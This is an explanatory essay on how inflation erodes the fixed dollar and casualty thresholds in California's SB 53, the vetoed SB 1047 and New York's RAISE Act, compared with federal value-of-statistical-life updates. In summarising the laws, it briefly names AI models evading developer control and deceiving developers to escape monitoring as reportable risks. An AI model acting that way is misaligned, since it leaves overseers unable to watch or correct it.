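# Inflation, economic growth and the fixed dollar thresholds in AI law

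## Death counts, dollar amounts and how a fixed sum loses value

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a September 2025 law, covers companies that build the most powerful AI models. It requires the largest of these companies to publish a plan for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk", and all of them to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk partly by size, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

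A billion dollars buys less each year that prices rise, and it is a smaller share of the economy each year that the economy grows. Neither change affects the threshold of fifty people. If the legislature leaves the dollar figure alone, the definition slowly changes without a vote. New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, also pairs a number of people with a sum of damage. Long before AI, Congress and federal agencies wrote fixed sums into the rules on labor disputes, accident reports, disaster aid and mergers, and they have dealt with inflation in very different ways.

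### Two triggers and the rate between them

Such a definition has a casualty trigger, which is a number of dead or injured people, and a dollar trigger, which is an amount of damage. Meeting either one satisfies the definition.

The kinds of incident that SB 53 covers suggest why a legislature would want both a casualty trigger and a dollar trigger. A model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack could wipe out billions of dollars in data and accounts, which SB 53 counts as property even though they are intangible. If the attack hurt no one, a casualty trigger alone would miss it. An engineered pathogen could kill thousands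 of people without damaging any buildings. A dollar trigger alone would miss those deaths unless the legislature assigned a dollar value to each one, which it doesn't have to do if it joins the two triggers with "or".

Dividing SB 53's dollar trigger by its casualty trigger gives an implied exchange rate of $20 million per person ($1 billion / 50 people). Calculating this rate at different times shows whether the relation between the two triggers has changed. The rate is only a way to compare them, because nothing in SB 53 lets one trigger make up for a shortfall in the other. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither trigger, although it would come to $1.7 billion if each death were counted as $20 million.

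The $20 million is also not a price per death, because serious injuries count toward the 50. Suppose an incident that just meets the threshold kills 10 people and seriously injures 40. If a serious injury is given a tenth of the weight of a death, the 50 casualties are equivalent to 14 deaths, and the rate is about $71 million per death. A different weight would give a different rate. The $20 million also differs from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Federal agencies estimate the VSL from evidence and update it, whereas the $20 million comes only from dividing the dollar threshold by the casualty threshold.

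The bill's history gives some reason to doubt that anyone set the rate deliberately. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft lists a casualty trigger of more than 100 people and a dollar trigger of $1 billion. The committee's analysis of the later text lists 50 people and the same $1 billion, which doubles the implied exchange rate from $10 million to $20 million per person.

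### Two ways to measure the drift

Threshold drift is the change in the size of a fixed dollar amount, relative to prices or to the whole economy, while the text of the law stays the same. Let D be the amount in the law, P a price index and Y nominal output, which is the dollar value of what the economy produces. The subscript 0 marks the year the law fixed the amount, and t marks a later year.

Real value = D / (Pₜ / P₀)

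Value relative to the economy = D / (Yₜ / Y₀)

A fixed sum's real value is its purchasing power in the dollars of the starting year. If prices double, $1 billion has a real value of $500 million. The sum's value relative to the economy is the amount that would have made up the same share of output in the starting year. Nominal output rises with both prices and the quantity of goods and services produced, so in a growing economy the relative value falls faster than the real value.

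The usual choice for P is the Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U), which tracks what city and suburban households pay for food, housing, fuel, medical care and other everyday purchases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) put it at 337.511 for October 2026, on a scale where the 1982–84 average is 100, so goods that cost $100 in 1982–84 cost about $338 in October 2026. The GDP deflator, which is nominal output divided by real output, covers everything the economy produces, including machinery, buildings and government services.

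Chen (2003), in *The Price of Macroeconomic Imprecision*, found that federal statutes naming a single price index strongly favor the CPI, and argued that the deflator is often the better measure, partly because the CPI tends to overstate inflation. The deflator is also worth considering for a trigger about property damage because households don't buy much of what an AI-enabled attack might destroy, such as power equipment or company servers.

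Earnings are a measure between prices and total output. Half of workers earn more than the median and half earn less. *Newsroom America*, in *Median Weekly Earnings Reach $1,232 in Third Quarter 2026* (2026), reported official figures showing that median earnings for full-time workers were up 1.5% on a year earlier, while the CPI-U was up 3.5%. Over that year, a threshold tied to median earnings would have risen less than one tied to prices, though over long periods it would have risen more.

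How far the yardsticks can diverge is clear from an example that Officer and Williamson, in *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, worked out for the Empire State Building, which cost about $41 million in 1931. They converted that cost into its 2011 equivalent by several measures:

| Yardstick | 2011 equivalent of the 1931 cost |
|---|---|
| GDP deflator | $507 million |
| Consumer prices | $606 million |
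| Production workers' pay | $2.15 billion |
| Output per person | $3.22 billion |
| Total output | $8.09 billion |

Switching between the two price indexes changes the answer by about a fifth, while switching from prices to total output changes it more than tenfold. If Congress had set a legal threshold of $41 million in 1931 and never changed it, by 2011 the threshold would have had the purchasing power of less than $3 million in 1931, and the same weight in the economy as roughly $200,000 had then.

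Which measure fits a catastrophe threshold depends on what the dollar trigger is meant to represent. A price index is the right correction if the trigger represents a certain amount of physical destruction, since the same damage should count equally however rich the country has become. If the trigger instead represents how serious a loss is for society, output is the better measure. MeasuringWorth's *Glossary of Terms* describes a project's cost relative to GDP as its importance to society as a whole. Economic growth also means that a given accident or attack would damage more property, and more expensive property, so a threshold corrected for inflation would still become easier to reach.

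The implied exchange rate is a figure per person, while total output grows partly because there are more people. In the Empire State Building example, population growth accounts for the whole gap between $3.22 billion and $8.09 billion. Dividing the rate by the growth of output per person shows whether it has kept up with how rich people are, and gives a slower decline than dividing by the growth of total output.

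### A billion dollars after ten and twenty years

Suppose prices rise by 2.5% a year and real output by 2%, neither of which is unusual. After t years, the real value of the dollar trigger is $1 billion / 1.025ᵗ, and its value relative to the economy is $1 billion / (1.025 × 1.02)ᵗ. The table also divides each amount by 50 people to show how the implied exchange rate changes.

| Years after the law fixes the sum | Real value | Real value per person | Value relative to the economy | Relative value per person |
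|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $20 million | $1 billion | $20 million |
| 10 | $781 million | $15.6 million | $641 million | $12.8 million |
| 20 | $610 million | $12.2 million | $411 million | $8.2 million |

At these rates, the trigger loses half its purchasing power in 28 years and half its size relative to the economy in under 16. After ten years, the legislature would have to raise the figure in the statute to about $1.28 billion to keep up with prices, or to about $1.56 billion to keep up with economic output.

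Recent inflation has been faster than the example assumes. Consumer prices rose by an average of about 4.1% a year over the five years ending October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*. That reduced the real value of a $1 billion threshold set in October 2021 to about $820 million, compared with $884 million if inflation had been 2.5% a year. The pace varied a good deal within those years. The Bureau reported a 12-month rate of 2.7% for November 2025, and EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026) gives 3.7% for September 2026. There is no official 12-month rate for October 2026 because a lapse in government funding stopped the Bureau from collecting prices in October 2025. SB 53 was enacted at the end of September 2025, so its dollar trigger lost about 3.6% of its purchasing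 power in its first year, falling to about $964 million in real terms.

Output has also grown faster recently than in the example. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) estimates that nominal output rose at an annual rate of 6.2% in that quarter, and real output at 4.3%. Growth in one quarter doesn't reliably predict growth over a decade, but if nominal output kept growing at 6.2%, a fixed sum would halve relative to the size of the economy in less than 12 years.

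### Triggers widen the law and fines weaken it

A cyberattack that destroys $800 million of property at 2025 prices and injures no one would fall short of SB 53's dollar trigger in 2025. After ten years of 2.5% inflation, an identical attack would cause $1.02 billion in damage and meet it. An attack that kills 45 people and damages little property would meet neither trigger in either year. Inflation makes the dollar trigger easier to meet but doesn't affect the casualty trigger, so the definition gives increasing weight to property loss.

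Inflation affects risk assessment as well as accident reporting. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk in advance, and as the fixed dollar threshold loses value, more property-loss scenarios count as catastrophic. This may be a drawback even for someone who wants the law to cover more, because the added coverage is only for property losses and its size depends on the inflation rate rather than on any judgment about which losses are catastrophic.

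Inflation has also eroded much smaller legal thresholds. Many US states treat a theft as a felony, which can bring a prison sentence, once the stolen goods are worth more than a fixed amount. Herring (2020), in *How inflation makes your state's criminal justice system harsher today*, found limits ranging from $200 in New Jersey to $2,500 in Texas and Wisconsin, and noted that many states had not raised theirs in years. As prices rise, stealing the same object can become a felony instead of a misdemeanor.

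The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles disputes between unions and employers, had set minimum annual sales for the firms whose cases it would take. In 1959 Congress barred the board from turning away firms that met the standards in force that August, so the board could not raise them. Congress had not mentioned inflation in its debates before the law passed. Meltzer and LaLonde (1980), in *Inflation and the NLRB*, calculated that by 1978 the standard for department stores, $500,000 in sales, was equivalent to $225,000 in 1959. From 1965 to 1978, the share of the board's unfair-labor-practice matters that involved firms with fewer than ten employees rose from 19.9% to 28.2%.

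Meltzer and LaLonde did not attribute all of the board's growing caseload to inflation. The economy had also grown, and Congress had added postal workers and the staff of nonprofit hospitals to the board's jurisdiction. The board's decisions also recorded only that a firm met the standard, not by how much. Meltzer and LaLonde noted that the effect of a given amount of inflation depends on how many firms did not already meet the standard. The effect on AI incidents likewise depends on how many fall below the threshold. If halving a damage threshold doubled the number of incidents above it, and smaller cuts worked in proportion, ten years of 2.5% annual inflation would add 28% to the number that qualify. Nobody knows whether losses from AI will follow this pattern, so the fall in the threshold's real value is much easier to calculate than the number of incidents it adds.

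Fixed fines lose value by the same formulas as fixed thresholds, but this weakens the law instead of broadening it. After 20 years of 2.5% inflation, an unadjusted $1 million fine will be worth only $610,000 in today's dollars, and it will be smaller still relative to the revenue of a company that has grown with the economy. Both effects can occur in one statute. SB 53 has a $1 billion damage trigger and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As prices rise, more scenarios and more companies will cross these thresholds, while any penalty with a fixed dollar maximum will deter companies less.

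## California and New York: an inflation clause in SB 1047, none in SB 53 or the RAISE Act

At the end of August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill whose dollar threshold would have risen with inflation every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also wrote SB 53, which the legislature passed a year later. SB 53 covers the same subject but has no inflation clause, and neither does New York's RAISE Act.

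SB 1047 would have been stricter than SB 53. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down before they began training it. It would also have barred them from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The definition of critical harm included the dollar threshold, so the threshold would have affected which models a company could lawfully release.

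### How SB 1047 would have adjusted its figures

Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with limited human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The definition also covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

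Under section 22602(g)(3), the $500 million would change every year from January 1, 2026. It would follow the California version of the CPI-U over the calendar year that had just ended, rounded to the nearest $100:

New amount = previous amount × (1 + California inflation over the past calendar year)

Adjusted for inflation, $500 million would become $515 million after one year at 3% and $530.45 million after two. After ten years at 2.5%, it would become about $640 million, which would buy what $500 million bought at the start.

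The adjustment required no vote or expert judgment. The clause named the agency that publishes the index, the state's Department of Industrial Relations, but did not assign anyone to announce the new amount. Companies, the attorney general and the courts could have calculated it themselves, though an official figure would have prevented disputes about which index values to use.

Even with a price index, the trigger would have shrunk relative to a growing economy. If real output grew by 2% a year, the adjusted amount would lose 18% of its size relative to the economy in ten years. An unadjusted amount would lose 36% if inflation were also 2.5% a year.

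The bill treated its other dollar amounts unevenly. Some of them concern fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further.

| Amount in SB 1047 | What it determined | How it would change |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Damage that counts as a critical harm | Yearly, with California consumer prices |
| $100 million | Training cost above which the bill covers a new model | Yearly, with California consumer prices |
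| $10 million | Cost above which a fine-tuned model counts as a new covered model | Yearly, with California consumer prices |
| $10 million | Cost test for a fine-tuned copy that counts as a derivative of the old model | No adjustment |
| 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | Maximum penalty for developers whose violation causes harm or an imminent threat | Moves with the cost of training |
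| $50,000, $100,000 and $10 million | Maximum penalties for auditors and operators of computing clusters | No adjustment |

Inflation adjustments would have made the two $10 million figures diverge. A fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that spent $10.2 million on fine-tuning and used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced a new covered model in 2025. After a 3% adjustment, the cost test for new covered models would have been $10.3 million, so an identical model would have cost too little for that category and used too many operations to be a derivative.

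This looks like an oversight. The inflation clause for training costs refers to "the dollar amount" in the singular, although its subdivision contains two different amounts. In the June 2024 draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces, the subdivision contained only the $100 million. The drafters added the $10 million later without changing the clause's wording. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, took the clause to cover both amounts in its summary, *SB 1047*.

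The developers' penalty needed no inflation clause because its maximum was a percentage of the model's training cost. For a first violation, the maximum would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train and $100 million for one that cost $1 billion. It would have risen with companies' spending on training, which can grow much faster than consumer prices.

Consumer prices were a questionable yardstick for adjusting the training-cost thresholds. According to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an earlier draft had covered any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations or expected to match the abilities of such a model. The revised draft required more than 10²⁶ operations and a cost above $100 million, with the dollar threshold adjusted for inflation. A training run of 10²⁶ operations that cost $100 million would be at both thresholds. If the price of cloud computing then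 halved while consumer prices rose by 3%, the same run would cost $50 million, and the cost threshold would be $103 million. A developer could then use up to 2.06 × 10²⁶ operations without coming under the bill.

The committee recognized part of this problem when it noted that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations might fall below $100 million, and that legislators might then have to change the threshold if such models turned out to be dangerous. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have slightly widened the gap between it and the training cost. A consumer price index suits the damage trigger better, because the cost of replacing buildings and equipment tends to rise with other prices, though it fits data and software only loosely.

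### "Mass casualties" without a number

SB 1047 specified its dollar trigger to the nearest $100 every year but never defined "mass casualties", so nobody can compute the bill's implied exchange rate between dollars and casualties. The rate would have been $50 million per person with a threshold of 10 people, $10 million with 50, and $5 million with 100. The casualty trigger was thus uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and a court would have had to settle the number in the first case that depended on it.

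An earlier version of SB 1047, as the Senate Judiciary Committee described it, counted mass casualties only for harms involving weapons. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes committed autonomously by a model counted only if they caused at least $500 million in damage. An attack on a power grid that killed hundreds of hospital patients but did $100 million in damage would not have counted, unless a court put a dollar value on the deaths. Amendments in June 2024 added "mass casualties or" before the dollar amount for both kinds of harm.

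The inflation clause would also have had some effect on the catch-all category, which covered harms "of comparable severity" to the listed ones. The $500 million was the only number available for that comparison, so if it had been fixed, inflation would have gradually lowered the standard for harms that the bill didn't list.

SB 1047 also had a separate procedure for updating the amounts of computing power that brought a model under the bill. California's Government Operations Agency would have updated them by regulation every year, starting by January 1, 2027. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity, would have had to approve the changes. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts. This division was sensible because the right compute threshold depends on how the technology develops, while correcting $500 million for inflation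 requires only a published index.

### SB 53: fixed sums and a review that passes over the damage figure

SB 53 uses three dollar amounts: the $1 billion in damage, the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a company a "large frontier developer", and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. None has an inflation clause. If SB 53 had copied the clause from SB 1047, its damage threshold would be on course to reach about $1.04 billion, given price rises since it became law.

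The $1 billion figure appears in two definitions of catastrophic risk in AGORA's copy of the law. The one in the Business and Professions Code governs what developers must publish and report, and the one in the Labor Code governs the protection of whistleblowers. The Labor Code definition applies to a somewhat wider group of models but uses the same two triggers. If an amendment changes the figure in only one definition, the law will have two different dollar triggers, much as SB 1047 would have had two cost tests.

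Section 22757.14 of SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after, on possible changes to the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, comments from industry and academics, and how easily a company can tell in advance whether the law will apply to it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) linked this review to the worry that more efficient training could produce risky models below the compute threshold.

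The list does not include "catastrophic risk." The department could therefore recommend raising the $500 million revenue test, on the ground that it no longer identifies "well-resourced" developers, but its assignment does not cover the $1 billion damage figure. The text does not forbid the department from commenting on that figure anyway. In either case, the department can only make recommendations, and any change requires a new law.

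An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027 onward, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a July 16 hearing. That power covered only which companies came under the bill, so the attorney general could not have used it to change the damage figure. Amendments in September replaced it with the department's advisory report.

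The review is also more expensive than an inflation clause. Updating $1 billion by the consumer price index would take someone a few minutes. The California Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), estimates the Department of Technology's costs at possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That may be a reasonable price for an assessment of where the frontier of AI lies.

### From $10 million to $20 million per person

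The casualty trigger fell from 100 people to 50 between the July text and the September 5 version, which doubled the implied exchange rate in dollars per casualty. In July the committee had called the original pair of triggers a high threshold that would capture only the most dire situations.

For the September 11 hearing, the committee prepared a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), which lists 13 changes that had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The list omits the halving of the casualty trigger, which widened the definition of catastrophic risk, and the analysis gives no reason for that change. The committee noted that the amendments had gone into print only late the week before, and that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on September 12, and Newsom signed it on September 29 (Office of Governor Newsom,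 *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

The $1 billion threshold stayed the same, but the damage that counted toward it changed. The July text referred to damage to "rights in money or property" from a single incident, scheme or course of conduct. The final text refers to damage to, or loss of, property from a single incident. If a model stole $50 million from each of 30 companies over several months, the thefts could have counted under the July text as one course of conduct worth $1.5 billion. Under the final text, a company could argue that they were 30 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

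The final text also excludes losses in the value of equity, meaning shares in a company. If a cyberattack destroys $200 million worth of data and the victim's shares then lose $5 billion in value, only the $200 million counts. Unlike the restriction to a single incident, which affects both triggers, this exclusion affects only the dollar trigger. The shift toward casualties was therefore probably somewhat larger than the change from $10 million to $20 million suggests.

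To keep the rate at $10 million while lowering the casualty trigger to 50, the legislature would have had to cut the dollar trigger to $500 million, the amount in SB 1047. If nobody amends the law, inflation will slowly have the same effect. With inflation at 2.5% a year, the real value of the $20 million rate will fall to $10 million in about 2053. At 4.1%, the average of the past five years, it will do so in the early 2040s.

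Other figures changed even more during drafting. The committee added a revenue test of $100 million in July, and this rose to $500 million in September. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Inflation of 2.5% a year would take more than 90 years to reduce its real value by that much. Such large, rapid changes suggest that the figures were negotiated rather than derived from an estimate of harm, which weakens the case for treating $1 billion as a carefully chosen amount that inflation will erode. However, legislators voted on a text containing each new figure, whereas inflation will change the figures' real value without a vote.

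### No recorded reason for dropping the clause

The legislature's discussion of SB 53 doesn't explain why the law has no inflation clause. The September committee analysis discusses at length how to keep the law up to date, but only with regard to which models and developers the law should cover. The floor analysis lists the amendments without discussing inflation.

Newsom's veto message for SB 1047, which the committee quotes at length, doesn't explain the omission either. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, without regard to whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He asked for a framework that could keep pace with the technology. He did not criticize the yearly adjustment of dollar amounts, which was one of the few parts of SB 1047 that would have updated automatically.

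After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier AI policy. The group's June 2025 report recommended mechanisms for updating specific numbers in the law and, where necessary, for replacing the measures themselves. That advice could easily have applied to the damage figure. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) includes a supporting letter from the Secure AI Project (one of the bill's sponsors) and its allies, which quotes the recommendation. The letter cites the attorney general's power to redefine "large developer" as an example of how SB 53 followed it, but the September amendments had already removed that power.

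The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill and argued that a revenue test was the wrong way to decide whom to regulate, because small companies can build dangerous models too. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The parts of their letter quoted in the analyses don't mention inflation.

Ignorance is unlikely to explain why SB 53 has no inflation clause. Wiener wrote both bills, and two of SB 1047's sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, also sponsored SB 53, so all three had worked on a bill with inflation clauses the year before. They may have chosen to leave later changes to the legislature, but then the yearly review would probably have included the damage figure.

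It seems more likely that the clause disappeared when the drafters replaced the old definition. The July text of SB 53 had the same triggers, 100 people and $1 billion, as the RAISE Act, which the New York legislature had just passed. The California committee remarked that the two bills defined risks in similar ways. If the drafters modeled their definition on New York's, they were working from one that had no inflation clause. The omission would also have been easy to miss, since inflation of a few percent a year makes little difference while a bill is under debate.

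### What the billion dollars decides in California

Under SB 53, the main duty of large frontier developers is to publish a framework explaining how they determine whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, and how they use outside evaluators. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that the law applies to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

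Suppose the worst plausible cyberattack by one company's model would injure nobody but destroy $800 million of property at 2025 prices. If inflation raises that loss above $1 billion within ten years, the company would have to address this risk in the framework and summarize its assessment in the report it publishes with each new model. If the company also uses the model internally, it would have to include the risk in the summaries it sends to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

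At first, inflation will have little practical effect on risk assessment. A company estimating the damage from a hypothetical cyberattack may arrive at a range of $300 million to $3 billion, and a 3% loss in the threshold's real value hardly matters next to that uncertainty. After 20 years the loss is 39%, which would start to matter even for rough estimates.

The $1 billion threshold will have a clearer effect on reporting, because reporting depends on damage that has already occurred. All frontier developers, including those below the revenue test, must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which is where the threshold applies. If an autonomous cyberattack causes just under $1 billion in damage one year, an equivalent attack a few years later could qualify because of inflation.

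For some other incidents, the 50-person threshold does not affect whether a report is due. A developer must report losing control of a frontier model, or the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it works), if even one person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Property damage has no such lower threshold, so when nobody is hurt, the developer's duty to report often depends on the $1 billion threshold. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring if this materially increases catastrophic risk, a test that includes the $1 billion threshold.

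The definition also affects what companies may say in public. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. A company that said in 2025 that its model posed no such risk might be right, because the worst plausible loss was $800 million. The same statement in 2035 about a model with the same abilities could be false, because replacing the same property would cost more. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest mistake about the effect of inflation would probably not lead to a penalty. Only large frontier developers can be fined for such statements.

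A lower real threshold gives employees more protection. SB 53 protects staff who handle critical safety incidents when they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. As prices rise, the same property damage is more likely to reach the fixed dollar threshold for a catastrophic risk, so a warning about it is more likely to be protected. Employees who report a violation of SB 53 itself are protected regardless of the amount of damage.

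The revenue test and the fine matter less. After ten years of 2.5% inflation, $500 million in revenue will be worth what $391 million was worth at the start. This makes no difference to Google or Microsoft, whose revenues are far above the threshold, but a smaller company that has trained a frontier model could cross it by growing only as fast as prices. The $1 million maximum fine is already small for the companies Brookings names, and inflation will reduce its real value. SB 1047's penalty of 10% of training costs would have reached $1 million for a model that cost only $10 million to train.

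### New York followed the same path

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed both houses of the legislature in 2025 with triggers of 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. An amendment in March 2026 lowered the casualty trigger to more than 50 people, the same as California's, and left the dollar trigger unchanged.

| Text | Casualty trigger | Dollar trigger | Implied exchange rate |
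|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million, adjusted yearly | Cannot be computed |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 people | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 people | $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 100 people | $1 billion | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 50 people | $1 billion | $20 million |

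New York's dollar trigger serves a similar purpose to California's. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act required developers to write down how they would reduce the risk of the harms it covered and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Its fines were larger than California's but were also fixed in dollars, with maximums of $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and $30 million for repeat violations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

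California's committee also pointed out that the 2025 RAISE Act lacked even an advisory review of whom the law should cover. The amended law has a new state office to oversee it, but an agency with general power to write rules normally can't change a number set by statute. Raising New York's $1 billion threshold would therefore most likely take another amendment.

For now, the two states' thresholds lose value together, and a company can use one figure for both. If only California raised its threshold to $1.3 billion, an incident with $1.1 billion in damage and no injuries would meet New York's threshold but not California's. A company operating in both states would probably base its risk assessments on the lower figure, so California's increase would lose much of its effect.

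## How federal agencies update the value of a statistical life each year

The $1 billion threshold in California's and New York's AI laws will stay the same until a legislature changes it, but federal agencies update the dollar value they use for lives almost every year. When the Department of Transportation (DOT) considers a safety rule, its analysts multiply the number of deaths the rule would prevent by the value of a statistical life (VSL) and compare the result with the rule's costs. The department's VSL rose from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025. The department calculated these increases using a formula and two published statistics, without a vote by Congress.

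### What the VSL measures

The Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the VSL with an example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year, so the VSL is $10 million. DOT's VSL of $14.2 million corresponds to $142 per person.

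Much of the evidence comes from wages. Economists compare jobs with different death rates and estimate how much extra employers must pay people to take the riskier ones. This method works only for small risks. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) assumes that someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk would pay $5,000 to avoid a risk five times as large. The assumption fails once the payment takes up a large part of a person's income. At the same rate, avoiding certain death would be worth $10 million, which hardly anyone could pay.

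### The Department of Transportation's formula

DOT updates its value with this formula:

VSLₜ = VSL₀ × (Pₜ / P₀) × (Iₜ / I₀)^ε

The subscript 0 marks the base year, 2012, and t marks the year of the new value. P is the consumer price index (CPI-U). I is real income, which DOT measures by median weekly earnings adjusted for inflation. The exponent ε, which DOT sets at 1, is the income elasticity of VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%.

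The department's update from 2012 to 2015 shows the steps:

1. The base value is $9.14 million.
2. Prices rose by 3.23%, which brings it to $9.14 million × 1.0323 = $9.44 million.
3. Real median earnings rose by 1.79%, which brings it to $9.44 million × 1.0179 = $9.60 million.
4. DOT rounds this to $9.6 million.

With ε at 1, the formula is simpler than it looks. Real earnings are nominal earnings W divided by the price index, so I = W / P. If the same index appears in both places, it cancels:

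VSLₜ = VSL₀ × (Pₜ / P₀) × (Wₜ / Pₜ) / (W₀ / P₀) = VSL₀ × (Wₜ / W₀)

The VSL therefore rises by the same percentage as median earnings, regardless of inflation. When earnings rise more slowly than prices, the VSL loses purchasing power. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, for example, median earnings rose by 1.5% and consumer prices by 3.5%. If they rose at those rates for a full year, the VSL would go from $14.2 million to $14.4 million, a fall of about 2% in real terms.

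DOT chose median earnings because it wanted a figure that reflects the typical traveler, and very high salaries raise the average but not the median. The department excludes income from sources other than work because it considers such income small for the average person its rules affect.

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page with values up to 2025, gives the whole series. These are some of the values:

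| Base year | VSL |
|---|---|
| 2012 | $9.1 million |
| 2015 | $9.6 million |
| 2018 | $10.5 million |
| 2019 | $10.9 million |
| 2020 | $11.6 million |
| 2021 | $11.8 million |
| 2023 | $13.2 million |
| 2025 | $14.2 million |

The average increase is about 3.5% a year, or (14.2 / 9.1)^(1/13) − 1. It was 2.6% a year up to 2019 and has been about 4.5% a year since.

Many low-paid workers lost their jobs in 2020, which raised median earnings among those still employed, so that year's 6.4% jump probably had little to do with what people would pay for safety. In 2021, when inflation picked up, the VSL rose by less than 2%. An index based on earnings can thus distort the VSL for a year or two, though the effect on a 13-year average is small.

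### Inflation and earnings in the Health and Human Services figures

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose rules cover food, medicines and health care, reaches almost the same number from a different starting point. For deaths prevented in 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million, all in 2025 dollars.

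*Updating Value per Statistical Life (VSL) Estimates for Inflation* (Robinson, Baxter and Raich, 2021) sets out HHS's method. HHS starts from a review of research that put the VSL at $9.0 million in 2013, within a range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million. Its analysts apply the same formula as DOT, with the same price index and an elasticity of 1. They also project the value forward, because a rule adopted now may prevent deaths for 20 years. To do this, they add expected growth in real earnings, which the Congressional Budget Office currently projects at 1.117% a year. They don't add future inflation, because they state all costs and benefits in the dollars of a single year. The central value reaches $15.6 million in 2035.

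HHS's VSL rose by about 55% in nominal terms between 2013 and 2025. The CPI-U averaged about 233 in 2013 and about 322 in 2025, so prices rose by about 38%. Real earnings account for the rest:

1.55 / 1.38 = 1.12

Real earnings grew by about 12% over the 12 years, or roughly 1% a year. Inflation alone would have raised the 2013 value of $9.0 million to $12.4 million, and the growth of real earnings added another $1.6 million.

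About two thirds of the increase is therefore inflation. Unlike a fixed threshold, a damage threshold tied to consumer prices, such as the one in SB 1047, would have kept up with most of the rise in the VSL over this period.

### When fifty lives reach a billion dollars

SB 53's triggers of 50 people and $1 billion work out to $20 million per person. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is based on small changes in risk and can't show what 50 deaths in one disaster are worth, so it is useful for this comparison only as a dollar figure per life that agencies keep up to date.

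At DOT's 2025 value, fifty lives come to 50 × $14.2 million = $710 million, which is $290 million short of the dollar trigger. If the VSL keeps rising by 3.5% a year, the number of years n until it reaches $20 million follows from:

14.2 × 1.035ⁿ = 20

n = ln(20 / 14.2) / ln(1.035) = 0.3425 / 0.0344 ≈ 10

The two amounts would meet in about 2035.

| Year | VSL at 3.5% growth | Fifty lives | Lives equivalent to $1 billion |
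|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $14.2 million | $710 million | 70 |
| 2030 | $16.9 million | $843 million | 59 |
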